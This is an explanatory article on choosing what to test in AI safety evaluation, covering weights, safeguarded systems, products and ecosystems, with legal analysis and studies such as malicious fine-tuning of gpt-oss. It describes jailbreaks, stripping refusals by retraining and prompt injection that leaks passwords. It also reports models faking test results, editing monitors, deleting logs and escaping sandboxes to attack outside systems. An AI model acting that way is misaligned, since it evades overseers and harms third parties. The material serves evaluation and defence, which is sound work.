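# Choosing what to test in AI safety evaluation: weights, safeguarded systems, products and ecosystems

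## The four things a safety test can be run on

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can cause a particular harm, or tends to. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes, outside auditors and companies deciding what to buy run them too. Each test has a unit of analysis, which is both the thing the testers run and the thing their conclusion is about. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, can be tested at four plausible units, and people can easily mistake a finding about one for a finding about another.

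A hypothetical model called Larch can serve as an example. It has a good deal of knowledge about laboratory biology, it writes decent code, and its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests.

At its most basic, Larch is a file of some hundreds of gigabytes of numbers. Suppose the developer publishes that file, or a thief copies it. Whoever has it can run Larch on rented computers with nobody watching, and can train it further. This copy at first refuses to help with a dangerous pathogen, but it complies after some cheap retraining.

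Most people use a model by sending requests to the developer's servers. A second program there reads each request and blocks those about dangerous biology, and the developer closes the accounts of people who keep trying. These users can't retrain the model because they have no access to its weights.

A software firm has built Larch into a coding assistant. Pathogens rarely come up in coding work. But the assistant reads web pages and runs commands on the customer's machine, so a page with planted instructions might get it to send out the customer's passwords.

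And Larch is one of a dozen models that a person can pick from. Someone it turns away can open another tab.

Whether Larch is safe depends on which of the four is being tested. On the pathogen question, the weights file is not safe, while the system on the servers mostly is. In the coding assistant, Larch's safety depends on what the assistant has permission to touch, and among the dozen it depends on what the other eleven will do. A finding that Larch refused 99% of dangerous requests could be correct for the servers but useless for judging the file.

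### The weights

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. Training sets them, and afterwards anyone who has them can copy, publish or further train them. If the developer lets anyone download them, Larch is an open-weight model.

The line between the weights and the rest of a system is not obvious. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory and technical documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They proposed that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, the exact plan of calculation that turns an input into an output. The architecture is included because the parameters do nothing without it. Most other things are outside the model, including the system prompt (standing instructions that an operator puts ahead of the user's words) and any database the model looks things up in. An adapter, a small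 set of extra trained parameters attached to a finished model, is part of the model, so a firm that attaches one to Larch has changed the model. Sun and colleagues leave open how large a change must be before the result should legally count as a new model. A tester can be stricter and treat any change to the trained parameters as a reason to test again.

Many developers screen requests and answers with a classifier, a separate program that blocks what it classifies as harmful. Because a classifier often has trained parameters of its own, Sun and colleagues answer "maybe" when they ask whether such a filter is part of a model. For safety testing, it is better to count the classifier as separate from the weights, even if it has trained parameters, because a thief who copies Larch's file does not get the classifier with it.

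Refusal training, by contrast, changes the weights themselves, so its effects travel with them. It is a form of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In this case, the examples teach the model to decline harmful requests. More fine-tuning can undo this training. To find out what a model knows without refusals getting in the way, developers keep a helpful-only model, a version they have trained or adjusted not to refuse.

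That version exists because testers ask about two separate things. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) divides most safety tests into tests of capability, or what a model can do, and tests of propensity, or how it tends to behave. A capability test might check whether Larch could explain how to culture a pathogen, and a propensity test whether it lies to its user, flatters them, or ignores an instruction when that makes a task easier. A helpful-only version works well for capability tests but poorly for propensity tests, because the developer has deliberately altered the behaviour they measure.

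### Why nobody tests weights entirely alone

Given some text, a language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce a sentence, other software has to supply the opening text, pick a token, add it to the text and run the model again until some rule stops it. Each of these steps can be done in different ways. For example, if a token's score is z, the software usually picks it with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called temperature. When T is near zero, the software picks the top-scoring token almost every time; at higher settings, it picks unlikely tokens more often. Two testers who run the same question through the same model file can get different answers just because of how the software picks tokens.

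The number of tries also matters. Suppose Larch gives a working answer to some dangerous question one time in a hundred. A tester who asks once will most likely see a failure, but one who asks a hundred times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of seeing at least one working answer, if the tries are independent.

The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. If Larch can run its own code and read the error messages, it will fix bugs that it can't fix in a single reply. Elicitation is the effort testers put into finding the prompt, settings and scaffold that draw out the most a model can do.

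Let S(w, c) be the score that weights w get in configuration c, where c covers the prompt, the settings and the scaffold. Every test of w uses some c. The claim that Larch *cannot* do something is about the highest value of S over every configuration that anyone could build. Testers try only some of them, so their best result is a lower bound. Eliciting a dangerous capability shows that Larch has it, but failing to elicit one doesn't rule it out, because a team with a better scaffold may succeed next month. A claim about Larch on the developer's own servers covers only one or a few configurations, so it is far easier to check, but it no longer applies once the developer changes the configuration. "Testing the weights" is then shorthand for a test in which the tester controls everything else and makes it as favourable to the model as possible.

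### Safeguarded systems and products

Researchers commonly call everything beyond the model the system. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI system as the whole piece of software, including ordinary parts such as the interface. In its example of a self-driving car, a good result for the model that recognises objects during parking does not make the car safe, because the car must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles. The paper also separates guardrails that developers train into the model from guardrails outside it. Larch's refusal training is an example of the first kind, and the program that screens its requests is an example of the second.

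*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), uses similar terms. It describes the model as the "core engine" and the system as the complete product around it. It also shows how the same fault can have different effects in a model and in a system. A general-purpose model that makes things up may state a false historical fact. A customer-service chatbot with the same weakness invents a refund policy, and an agent, which can act as well as talk, may pay out the wrong refund.

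Both accounts use one word for two units that are better treated separately, because different people control them. A safeguarded system is a model together with the classifiers, monitoring, account rules and other protections that its provider runs around it. A product is a safeguarded system as people use it, with its instructions, interface, memory, tools and users. Larch's developer runs one set of classifiers, but a hundred firms may each build a product on top of them. The developer has to fix a classifier that misses a dangerous request, while the software firm has to fix a coding assistant that has access to passwords it never needed.

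Courts and regulators have already had to distinguish a model from the product built on it. Sun and colleagues describe the AlienChat case in China, in which a court convicted the developers of a chat application over obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added drew out the material. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI had handled personal data in training, but it banned the service, ChatGPT. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, though the data may already have affected the weights, which a remedy aimed at the service could not change.

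Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now sells something close to a real Larch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations with identical weights. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. The same weights also power Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for weaknesses and suggests repairs for a person to review. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, describes the same arrangement of one model with two levels of protection.

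The two configurations score differently. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) cites a footnote in Anthropic's own results showing that the cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, by 5.1 points, on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. This is partly because a safeguarded system can contain more than one model. When a safeguard on Fable triggers, the system may pass the request to an older, weaker Claude model. By paddo's reading of the system card, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests was on that fallback model, so testing only the main weights would have missed them all.

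The product layer also changes results. When Anthropic tested the 5.1 model on claude.ai, its chat site, the safety instructions in the site's system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that a model's output changes with the modality of the exchange and whether the model can search the web. Tests through an API, which programs use to send requests directly to a model, can therefore miss what people get on the site or in the app.

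### The ecosystem, and the person who means harm

*AI Safety* (2026) notes that a system and everything that guards it can together be examined as a single system, one level up. The highest level is the ecosystem: all the models and tools available at a given time, including modified copies, and the ways people use them together. For Larch, the ecosystem includes rival chatbots, open-weight models, retrained copies of those models and any other software that does part of the job. A substitute is any of these that a person could use for the same purpose. No one can test the whole ecosystem, and its contents change with every release, so a finding about it needs a date. Substitutes are also why some evaluators report marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline, while others report absolute risk, the total. Open-weight models matter a lot to both measures. Their misuse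 is harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026.

Which parts of the ecosystem matter depends on the threat model, which is a description of who might cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. A bored teenager will try the chatbot that is already on their phone, whereas a funded group can rent computers and retrain an open-weight model. The term comes from computer security, where it has a narrower meaning. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects that threat modelling is meant to protect a system from its surroundings, while AI safety is mostly about harm that the system causes to its surroundings. On that view, a threat is only one type of hazard. The objection is fair, but the broader use has stuck. The practical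 danger is that a threat model will list only attackers and leave out accidents, such as a coding assistant deleting a customer's files.

Attackers usually try to get past safeguards with a jailbreak, a way of wording or arranging a request so that a model or system complies when it should refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works for most harmful requests in a domain. It is much more serious because the attacker doesn't have to start over with each request.

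Someone who gets an answer from a model still has more to do before they can cause harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of a model's capability, which examine its outputs, from tests of whether it is useful to someone. Usefulness is measured as uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI than without it. An uplift study gives the same task to people with and without the model and compares their results. Larch might pass every virology exam and still give almost no uplift if people can find the same facts with a search, or if the hard part is the lab work.

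### From model cards to system cards

Developers publish their test results in a document that accompanies the model. Sun and colleagues trace how its name changed. OpenAI issued a "model card" for GPT-3 in 2020 and a "system card" for GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic wrote model cards up to Claude 3.5 and switched to system cards with Claude 3.7 in 2025. The name changed as companies began to ship filters and standing instructions together with the model. But readers can't rely on the name to tell what a document covers. Google DeepMind kept the title "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro in 2025, though the document covers product-level protections such as safety filtering.

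In its September 2026 card, Anthropic commits to stating in each section which configuration it tested. This is good practice, but the wording can still mislead. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in the summary and "no safeguards" in a later passage. It also says the helpful-only version, a different model, comes without "any safeguards". Mythos 5.1 still refuses malicious coding requests at about the same rate as other recent Claude models, so it evidently has refusal training but lacks some of the protection outside the weights. Anthropic ran its test of automated influence campaigns on the helpful-only version, so a reader who assumed "no safeguards" always meant the same thing would be comparing results from two different models.

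### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineering, which took shape around 1950 in response to spaceflight and some military technology, already assesses a whole system in the place where people will use it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this downstream safety. The analyst starts from a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump set to the wrong dose, and works back to the faults that could produce it. The result is often a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one defined environment. Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the robot mainly puts maintenance staff at risk, so the key control is a way to switch off its autonomy before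 they step in.

McDermid and colleagues use the term "upstream safety" for work on frontier AI, which examines what a general model can do regardless of who uses it or where. They point out that downstream engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure per million hours, while tests of language models have found that jailbreaks succeed tens of percent of the time. Whether that gap is alarming depends on the context of use, which the upstream frameworks mostly leave out.

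The omission arises because it is hard to analyse a part without knowing where it will be used. Car makers have a procedure for doing this, but McDermid and colleagues, one of whom advised on such a case, found it difficult even for an electric motor, which might drive one wheel or a whole axle. The file of Larch's weights comes with no list of the systems it might go into. Some researchers conclude that safety is not a property a model can have. Upstream testers respond to the missing list by asking what the most dangerous users could do with the file, and leave the risks in the care home and the factory to whoever builds the robot.

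## Stating the decision and choosing the unit that fits it

People commission a safety test to help them make a decision, and most of the test's design follows from that decision. Before choosing a test, they should write down the decision, the harm they fear and who would cause it, in one sentence if they can. For example, they might write "Should we publish Larch's weights, given that a small group with some laboratory training might use them to culture a pathogen?" rather than "Is Larch safe?", which leaves out all three.

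If testers don't specify the harm, they tend to use whatever set of harmful prompts they already have. If they don't specify the actor, nobody can tell which safeguards matter, because some people can retrain a model and others can't. If they don't specify the decision the test should inform, the test may be sound and still leave everyone unsure what to do with the result.

The common decisions differ in what they hand over, and in whether the people who made them can change course later.

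| Decision | What changes hands | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Anyone gets the file, to run and retrain anywhere | None |
| Open an API | Customers get answers from the provider's servers | The provider can tighten or close access |
| Deploy inside the company | The model gets access to the company's code and machines | The company can stop it, but can't always undo what it did |
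| Buy a product | The vendor's system gets access to the buyer's data and customers | The buyer can leave when the contract allows |
| Set national policy | Many developers get the same rule at once | Slow |

Publishing weights calls for the most pessimistic test because the weights stay in circulation while other people's scaffolds and retraining methods improve, whereas a developer can patch a flaw in a classifier that runs on its own servers. Internal deployment is the easiest decision to overlook because no launch prompts a test. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release.

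Some decisions take more than one sentence to state. A company that opens an API also stores the model weights, which somebody could steal, so the risk of theft needs its own sentence and its own test.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best-known case for looking beyond the model. *AI safety is not a model property* argues that, with a few exceptions, a safety question is well posed only if it specifies the context in which people will use the model.

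Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email might tell someone that a project deadline is close and that they need to open a link. The harm is in the web page behind the link, not in the text of the email, and the attacker has no reason to show the model that page. In their own small tests, they found that language models write persuasive emails of this kind, using public information to tailor them to a person. They argue that the only way to make a model refuse to write such emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all.

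Suppose a marketer and a criminal send Larch exactly the same request, x. Larch's only input is x, so it refuses both with the same probability, r(x). If it refuses 90% of the criminals who send x, it also refuses 90% of the marketers. Better refusal training can't separate the two, because the difference between them isn't in the input. The criminal doesn't need a jailbreak, since nothing in the request would trigger a refusal.

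How much this matters depends on who else sends the same request. Millions of people want help with ordinary emails, so refusing them all would be absurd. Narayanan and Kapoor extend the point to biological weapons, arguing that the information is already on the internet, that the hard steps are in the laboratory, and that most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general. This example is weaker because how much a model helps beyond what a search engine offers is an empirical question, and an answer from early 2024 won't hold for much stronger models. Some requests, such as how to make a named pathogen spread more easily, also come from few innocent people, so refusing them does little harm.

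Narayanan and Kapoor concede two exceptions within misuse. One is sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model needs no context to refuse. The other is copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They had at first listed sexual images of adults made without consent as an exception, but a reader persuaded them that this example supports their rule, because the model can't know whether the person in the picture agreed. They still think it's worthwhile for a developer to block all nudes, because people lose much less from that than from a ban on emails.

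EU legislators have since had to deal with the same missing fact. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, prohibits AI systems that are intended to produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, or that foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, list refusal training and data cleaning as safeguards alongside filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. For systems intended to make intimate images, they also call for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent, which has to be done outside the model.

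Cullen O'Keefe replied to the essay two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He agrees with a number of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejects their blanket claim that safety is not a model property. He argues that it sometimes is, in the sense that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model. In his view, other interventions belong in the system or the place of deployment, and choosing between them takes skill.

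The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they don't consider red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or aligning models useless. They argue that a model often lacks the facts that make a request harmful. O'Keefe's argument is about where an intervention works. If Larch's developer removed detailed virology from the training data, the weights might be less useful to a thief. That safety intervention on the model would work without any context, such as who the thief is, but it would also make Larch worse for virologists. O'Keefe's sense of "model property" is thin, though, because a change to the model can lower a risk even when testing the model isn't enough to measure that risk.

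The context argument is weaker outside misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think it still applies, but less strongly, to many accidents, biased outputs and planted instructions, and they don't work through those cases. They accept that studying models makes sense when people rely on bad legal or medical advice. The case least like phishing is a model that misbehaves on its own, for instance by faking a test result to finish a task. Nobody is hiding a purpose from the model, and every product that uses its weights inherits the tendency. A test of the model can find that tendency, although the damage will still depend on what the model is allowed to access.

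Agents also complicate the phishing example, where the argument depends on the context being missing. A criminal who asks one agent to build the fake page, write the email and collect the passwords has supplied that context. The criminal can hide it again by splitting the job between accounts, but that takes more work.

### A rule for choosing the unit

Neither essay gives testers a procedure. The rule below is inferred from their arguments and the threat model, and no standards body has published it.

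1. Include every component the harm depends on.
2. Leave out every safeguard the relevant actor can remove.
3. If the claim is about change in the world, include the alternatives that actor would turn to.

Every component is included because leaving one out can make a test exaggerate or miss the danger. Larch's emails seem more dangerous than they are when tested without the mail filter, while a test of the coding assistant misses the danger if the assistant has no access to passwords. Safeguards count as components here because they also affect whether the harm happens.

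Testers can limit the unit to whatever differs between the options under consideration, or whatever the actor could change. They can hold everything else fixed and write down what they assumed. Without such a limit, the unit would have to include everything a harm depends on, even the electricity supply.

The test should cover the components the harm depends on, except any safeguards the actor can remove. Including those safeguards would base the safety claim on protection that the actor can remove at will.

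Removing a safeguard is different from getting past it. A customer on Larch's API can't switch off the classifier but may find a jailbreak that gets past it, so the classifier stays in the test and the testers attack it. Whether an actor can remove a safeguard or only get past it depends on access, money and skill, so the threat model has to state the actor's resources. In accidents, people can disable safeguards without trying to. If employees approve every warning without reading it, for example, a tester should assume the warning gives little protection.

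Alternatives enter only with certain claims. "Larch can help a novice culture this pathogen" is a claim about Larch, and it stays true if ten other models can do the same. "Releasing Larch will make an attack more likely" is a claim about a difference:

P(harm if Larch is released) − P(harm if it is not)

In both terms the actor can use whatever else exists, so a tester can't estimate the second term without examining the substitutes. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of comparison for decisions about open models. The difference can be small even when the harm is large, because several companies may be contributing to it.

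### Four harms, four units

In the first case, Larch's developer is deciding how much to spend on protecting the model's weights, which it fears a state-backed group will steal to help make a pathogen. The harm depends on the weights, software to run them, a scaffold, and people with a laboratory. The test should leave out the classifiers and account rules, because they stay on the developer's servers. It should also leave out refusal training, which comes with the weights, because a group that can break into a well-defended company can probably remove it by fine-tuning. The developer should therefore test a helpful-only version of the weights in the best scaffold the testers can build, ideally with people attempting some of the laboratory steps. To claim that a theft would make an attack more likely, it must also compare the results with those from open-weight models, which the group could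 download without stealing anything.

Suppose a government wants fewer people to lose their passwords to phishing and is considering requiring developers to train models to refuse phishing requests. The actor is an ordinary criminal with a chatbot account. The harm depends on the email, the fake page, the mail filter and the person who clicks. The criminal can't remove the recipient's filter, so the evaluation should include it. It should also include Larch's refusal training, though that training doesn't help when the request reads like office mail. The government's claim is that the requirement would reduce password theft, so the criminal's alternatives matter too. These include other chatbots, open-weight models, old templates and writing the email by hand. The unit is therefore the ecosystem, together with the defences around the recipient. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort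 into those defences, such as email scanners and lists of malicious links.

Larch's developer has a narrower question about phishing. It wants to know whether it notices accounts that run campaigns, so the unit to test is the safeguarded system. Narayanan and Kapoor expect detecting such accounts to be much easier than building refusals into the model, because an analyst can review hundreds of requests from one account and may also have the attack itself as evidence. They noted in 2024 that developers had published too little to show how well such monitoring works.

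A chatbot that worsens a user's crisis is a different problem, because nobody intends the harm. Suppose a company is about to buy a companion app built on Larch, and it worries about a user who has talked to the app every night for a month and has started to describe suicidal thoughts. The harm depends on how Larch responds to distress, but also on the app's standing instructions, its memory of earlier nights, the length of the conversation, what the screen offers besides more chat, and the user's state. Single questions sent through the API would leave out most of this. The test should include people who close the pop-up with a helpline number and give a false age, since a user can do both. It should also include the check on the company's servers that sends alarming conversations to a trained person, because the user can't switch it off.

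The unit here is the product with its users. If the buyer is asking whether this app harms people, the evaluation doesn't need to consider what users would do without it. It would need to if the buyer claimed that the app leaves users better off than they would be without it, since some would have called a friend and others would have talked to nobody.

Finally, suppose the developer wants to let Larch write code and run experiments inside the company, but fears it will sabotage the work. The relevant actor is now the model. The harm depends on Larch's trained tendencies, so the testers need the version the company will run, because a helpful-only copy may behave differently. The harm also depends on the scaffold, Larch's permissions, the monitoring and the staff who review its work.

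To apply the rule on removable safeguards, the testers have to check what those permissions would let Larch switch off. Pistillo notes that an AI system automating AI research may need access to computing power and to the company's code, including information about its security and oversight mechanisms. If Larch can edit the program that monitors it, or delete the logs, the testers should assume that those protections are gone. They should assume the same of a sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed, if the agent can get out, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The unit to test is the internal deployment as configured, and it changes whenever someone grants Larch a new permission. The testers usually don't need to compare Larch with alternatives, because the company wants to know whether this deployment will harm it. They do need to if the company claims that Larch is no riskier than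 the employees or the older model it replaces.

### Units that the law has already chosen

Legal duties may also determine the unit before a developer writes any threat model. The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems. Its *Article 2* applies the law to providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, and to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Putting into service includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU.

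The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a guide, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites a recital under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained in the usual way on large amounts of data, should qualify. An AI system is a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A model is a component of an AI system and needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a system.

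The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to record how they trained and tested the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. This last duty partly addresses the problem that McDermid and colleagues described, where the maker of a part doesn't know what it will go into. The maker must pass on what it knows about the part, and the builder has to work out the rest. A provider that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the duties to record training and testing and to inform builders, unless the model carries systemic risk.

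The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale to other companies and the public. Article 55 requires providers of models that pose this risk to evaluate them, including by "adversarial testing of the model", and to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the models' development, release or use. These two duties may call for testing different units. A company that focused on the words "of the model" could test the weights thoroughly and learn nothing about whether its classifiers work. To assess the risks from "use", it would have to test the system as well.

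For the coding assistant, Larch's developer has the duties for the model, and the software firm has any duties for the system. If the developer sells its own chatbot, it has both. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, plus systems built on them when the same corporate group makes both, with some exceptions. National authorities supervise most other systems. Responsibility for a fault in how Larch and another firm's assistant work together could therefore be split between two companies and two regulators.

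### Whether the EU rules cover testing before release

The AI Act doesn't apply to "research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it reaches the market or goes into service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. This wording became a current concern after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that unreleased models had left their sandbox and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic reported similar incidents. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

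The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use of a model, including tests like these, might count as placing it on the market. It said it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He thinks the Act needs an update if the exemption covers such tests, because the risk arises once the technology exists. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argued that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets into the real world.

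Before these incidents, Pistillo, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, had set out the case for covering internal deployment. To be useful inside a company, a model needs tools and permissions, and adding them makes it part of a system. When the company supplies that system for its own use in the EU, it puts the system into service. Under Recital 97 of the Act, a model that its provider has built into its own system counts as placed on the market once the system is in service, so the duties for models apply too.

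Parts of the EU AI Act can be read the other way. The clause of Article 2 that brings providers under the Act mentions putting into service only for systems, not for general-purpose models. Recital 97 excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market, although it also provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Act also exempts models and systems developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which treats small-scale laboratory work under controlled conditions differently from research aimed at a product. He admits that scale is an awkward test, since some projects that are clearly scientific, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are very large.

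Pistillo's argument works better for an agent that staff use every day than for a model in a pre-release test. A company running a cybersecurity test before release is testing in the ordinary sense of the word. The exception for real-world conditions might still bring such a test under the Act, but it fits a planned trial better than an unintended escape. The law is unclear, but under the three-part rule the unit for this harm is clearly the pre-release model together with its tools and the sandbox, minus any safeguards the testers have turned off.

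### What California regulates

California's law is clearer about internal use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), signed that September, places its duties on the developers of frontier models, which it defines by a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Narayanan and Kapoor had called that threshold rather arbitrary when policymakers were converging on it.

It is hard to tell from a legal label which unit a law covers. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The EU uses almost the same words to define an AI *system*. Someone comparing compliance documents from the EU and California therefore can't assume that "model" means the same thing in both.

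The California law covers catastrophic risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. "Storage" matters because weights can be stolen, which makes them potentially dangerous before anyone outside the company has used them. "Use" includes use inside the company, and large developers must assess and manage the risk from it. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they must also report those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and a published system card can meet some of the law's other disclosure duties.

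However, the harm must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A stolen Larch that helped with a pathogen could qualify, and so could an internal agent that caused a disaster. Ordinary phishing and the companion app would almost certainly fall below the threshold, even if they harmed many more people in total, because they would harm them one at a time. A company worried about those harms would have to decide for itself which unit to test.

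## Testing the weights with safeguards removed

A developer should test the weights without safeguards when deciding whether to publish them or how much to spend protecting them from theft, because its classifiers and account rules won't apply to a copy that someone else runs.

The same test gives a ceiling on capability, which is useful even for a model that will only run on the developer's servers. If Larch can't help with a pathogen when its refusals are removed, it has good tools and an expert is asking the questions, a customer who jailbreaks it probably won't get that help either. A high score is less conclusive, because it means that something other than a lack of capability has to prevent the harm, and the developer has to test that separately.

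Developers of open-weight models have often reported how frequently the released version refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that a determined attacker will modify the released version. Suppose Larch refuses 99% of dangerous requests and a rival model refuses 60%. Once an attacker has trained the refusals out of both, the more dangerous model is the one that is more capable in virology, which the refusal rates don't measure.

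A refusal can also hide what a model knows. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI gave gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, a test requiring long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, the model scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to build the most dangerous version of it that an outsider could make, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure sum in US dollars on computing time. This attacker can't afford to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, so the published weights would be useful to them.

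Wallace and colleagues reduced the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability. They also trained it with reinforcement learning (RL), a method in which a model attempts tasks and the behaviour that earns a reward is strengthened. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text.

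They compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. In biology they used a helpful-only o3, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model counts as High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A score below o3's therefore suggested that gpt-oss was below High too.

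| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point higher on one, lower on three | Generally the most capable |
| SecureBio's four biology tests | About level on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Cybersecurity tests | No better on any | Not compared |

Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for the tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. The retrained gpt-oss falls below o3 on OpenAI's own tests, but the two models are about equal on SecureBio's. The margin below "High" therefore looks thinner than Wallace and colleagues imply when they say that the retrained model falls below o3 overall. The retrained model remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, a task that is closer than a written exam to what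 a struggling novice would need.

The extra training barely helped in cybersecurity. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 made any progress in the simulated networks without hints. In biology, most of the improvement had come from removing refusals and adding browsing, but the original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

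The study's main weakness is that the rival open-weight models didn't get the same training, so, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, it underestimates what those models could do at worst. An attacker could also retrain DeepSeek's model, which would probably improve it, so gpt-oss's true lead was probably smaller than 3 to 5 points. For OpenAI's decision, this error is on the cautious side, because it makes the release look like a bigger step than it was. But it could lead a government to underestimate the danger of the open-weight models already in circulation.

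Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to what was freely available, but wouldn't advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. They also warned against considering only the risk each release adds, since a series of small increases could together reach a dangerous level.

### The safety gap

OpenAI's test was expensive, and few outsiders have the same training methods. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has published cheaper tools for a narrower measurement. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines the safety gap as a model's dangerous capability with its safeguards removed, minus its dangerous capability with them in place.

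Ideally, a tester would ask realistic dangerous questions and have experts mark the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such question set, and publishing one would be risky. They instead measure two things separately. Accuracy, A, is the share of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity that the model gets right. These questions are harmless in themselves but test related knowledge. Compliance, C, is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers. They multiply the two to estimate effective dangerous capability:

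safety gap = (A × C with safeguards removed) − (A × C with safeguards in place)

To keep refusals out of the accuracy score, the toolkit compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as its first token, and counts the most probable letter as the model's answer. This gives an answer even when the model's most likely reply is a refusal.

Dombrowski and colleagues ran these tests on versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight family, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy in biology rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. However, the original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while those without safeguards answered up to 95%.

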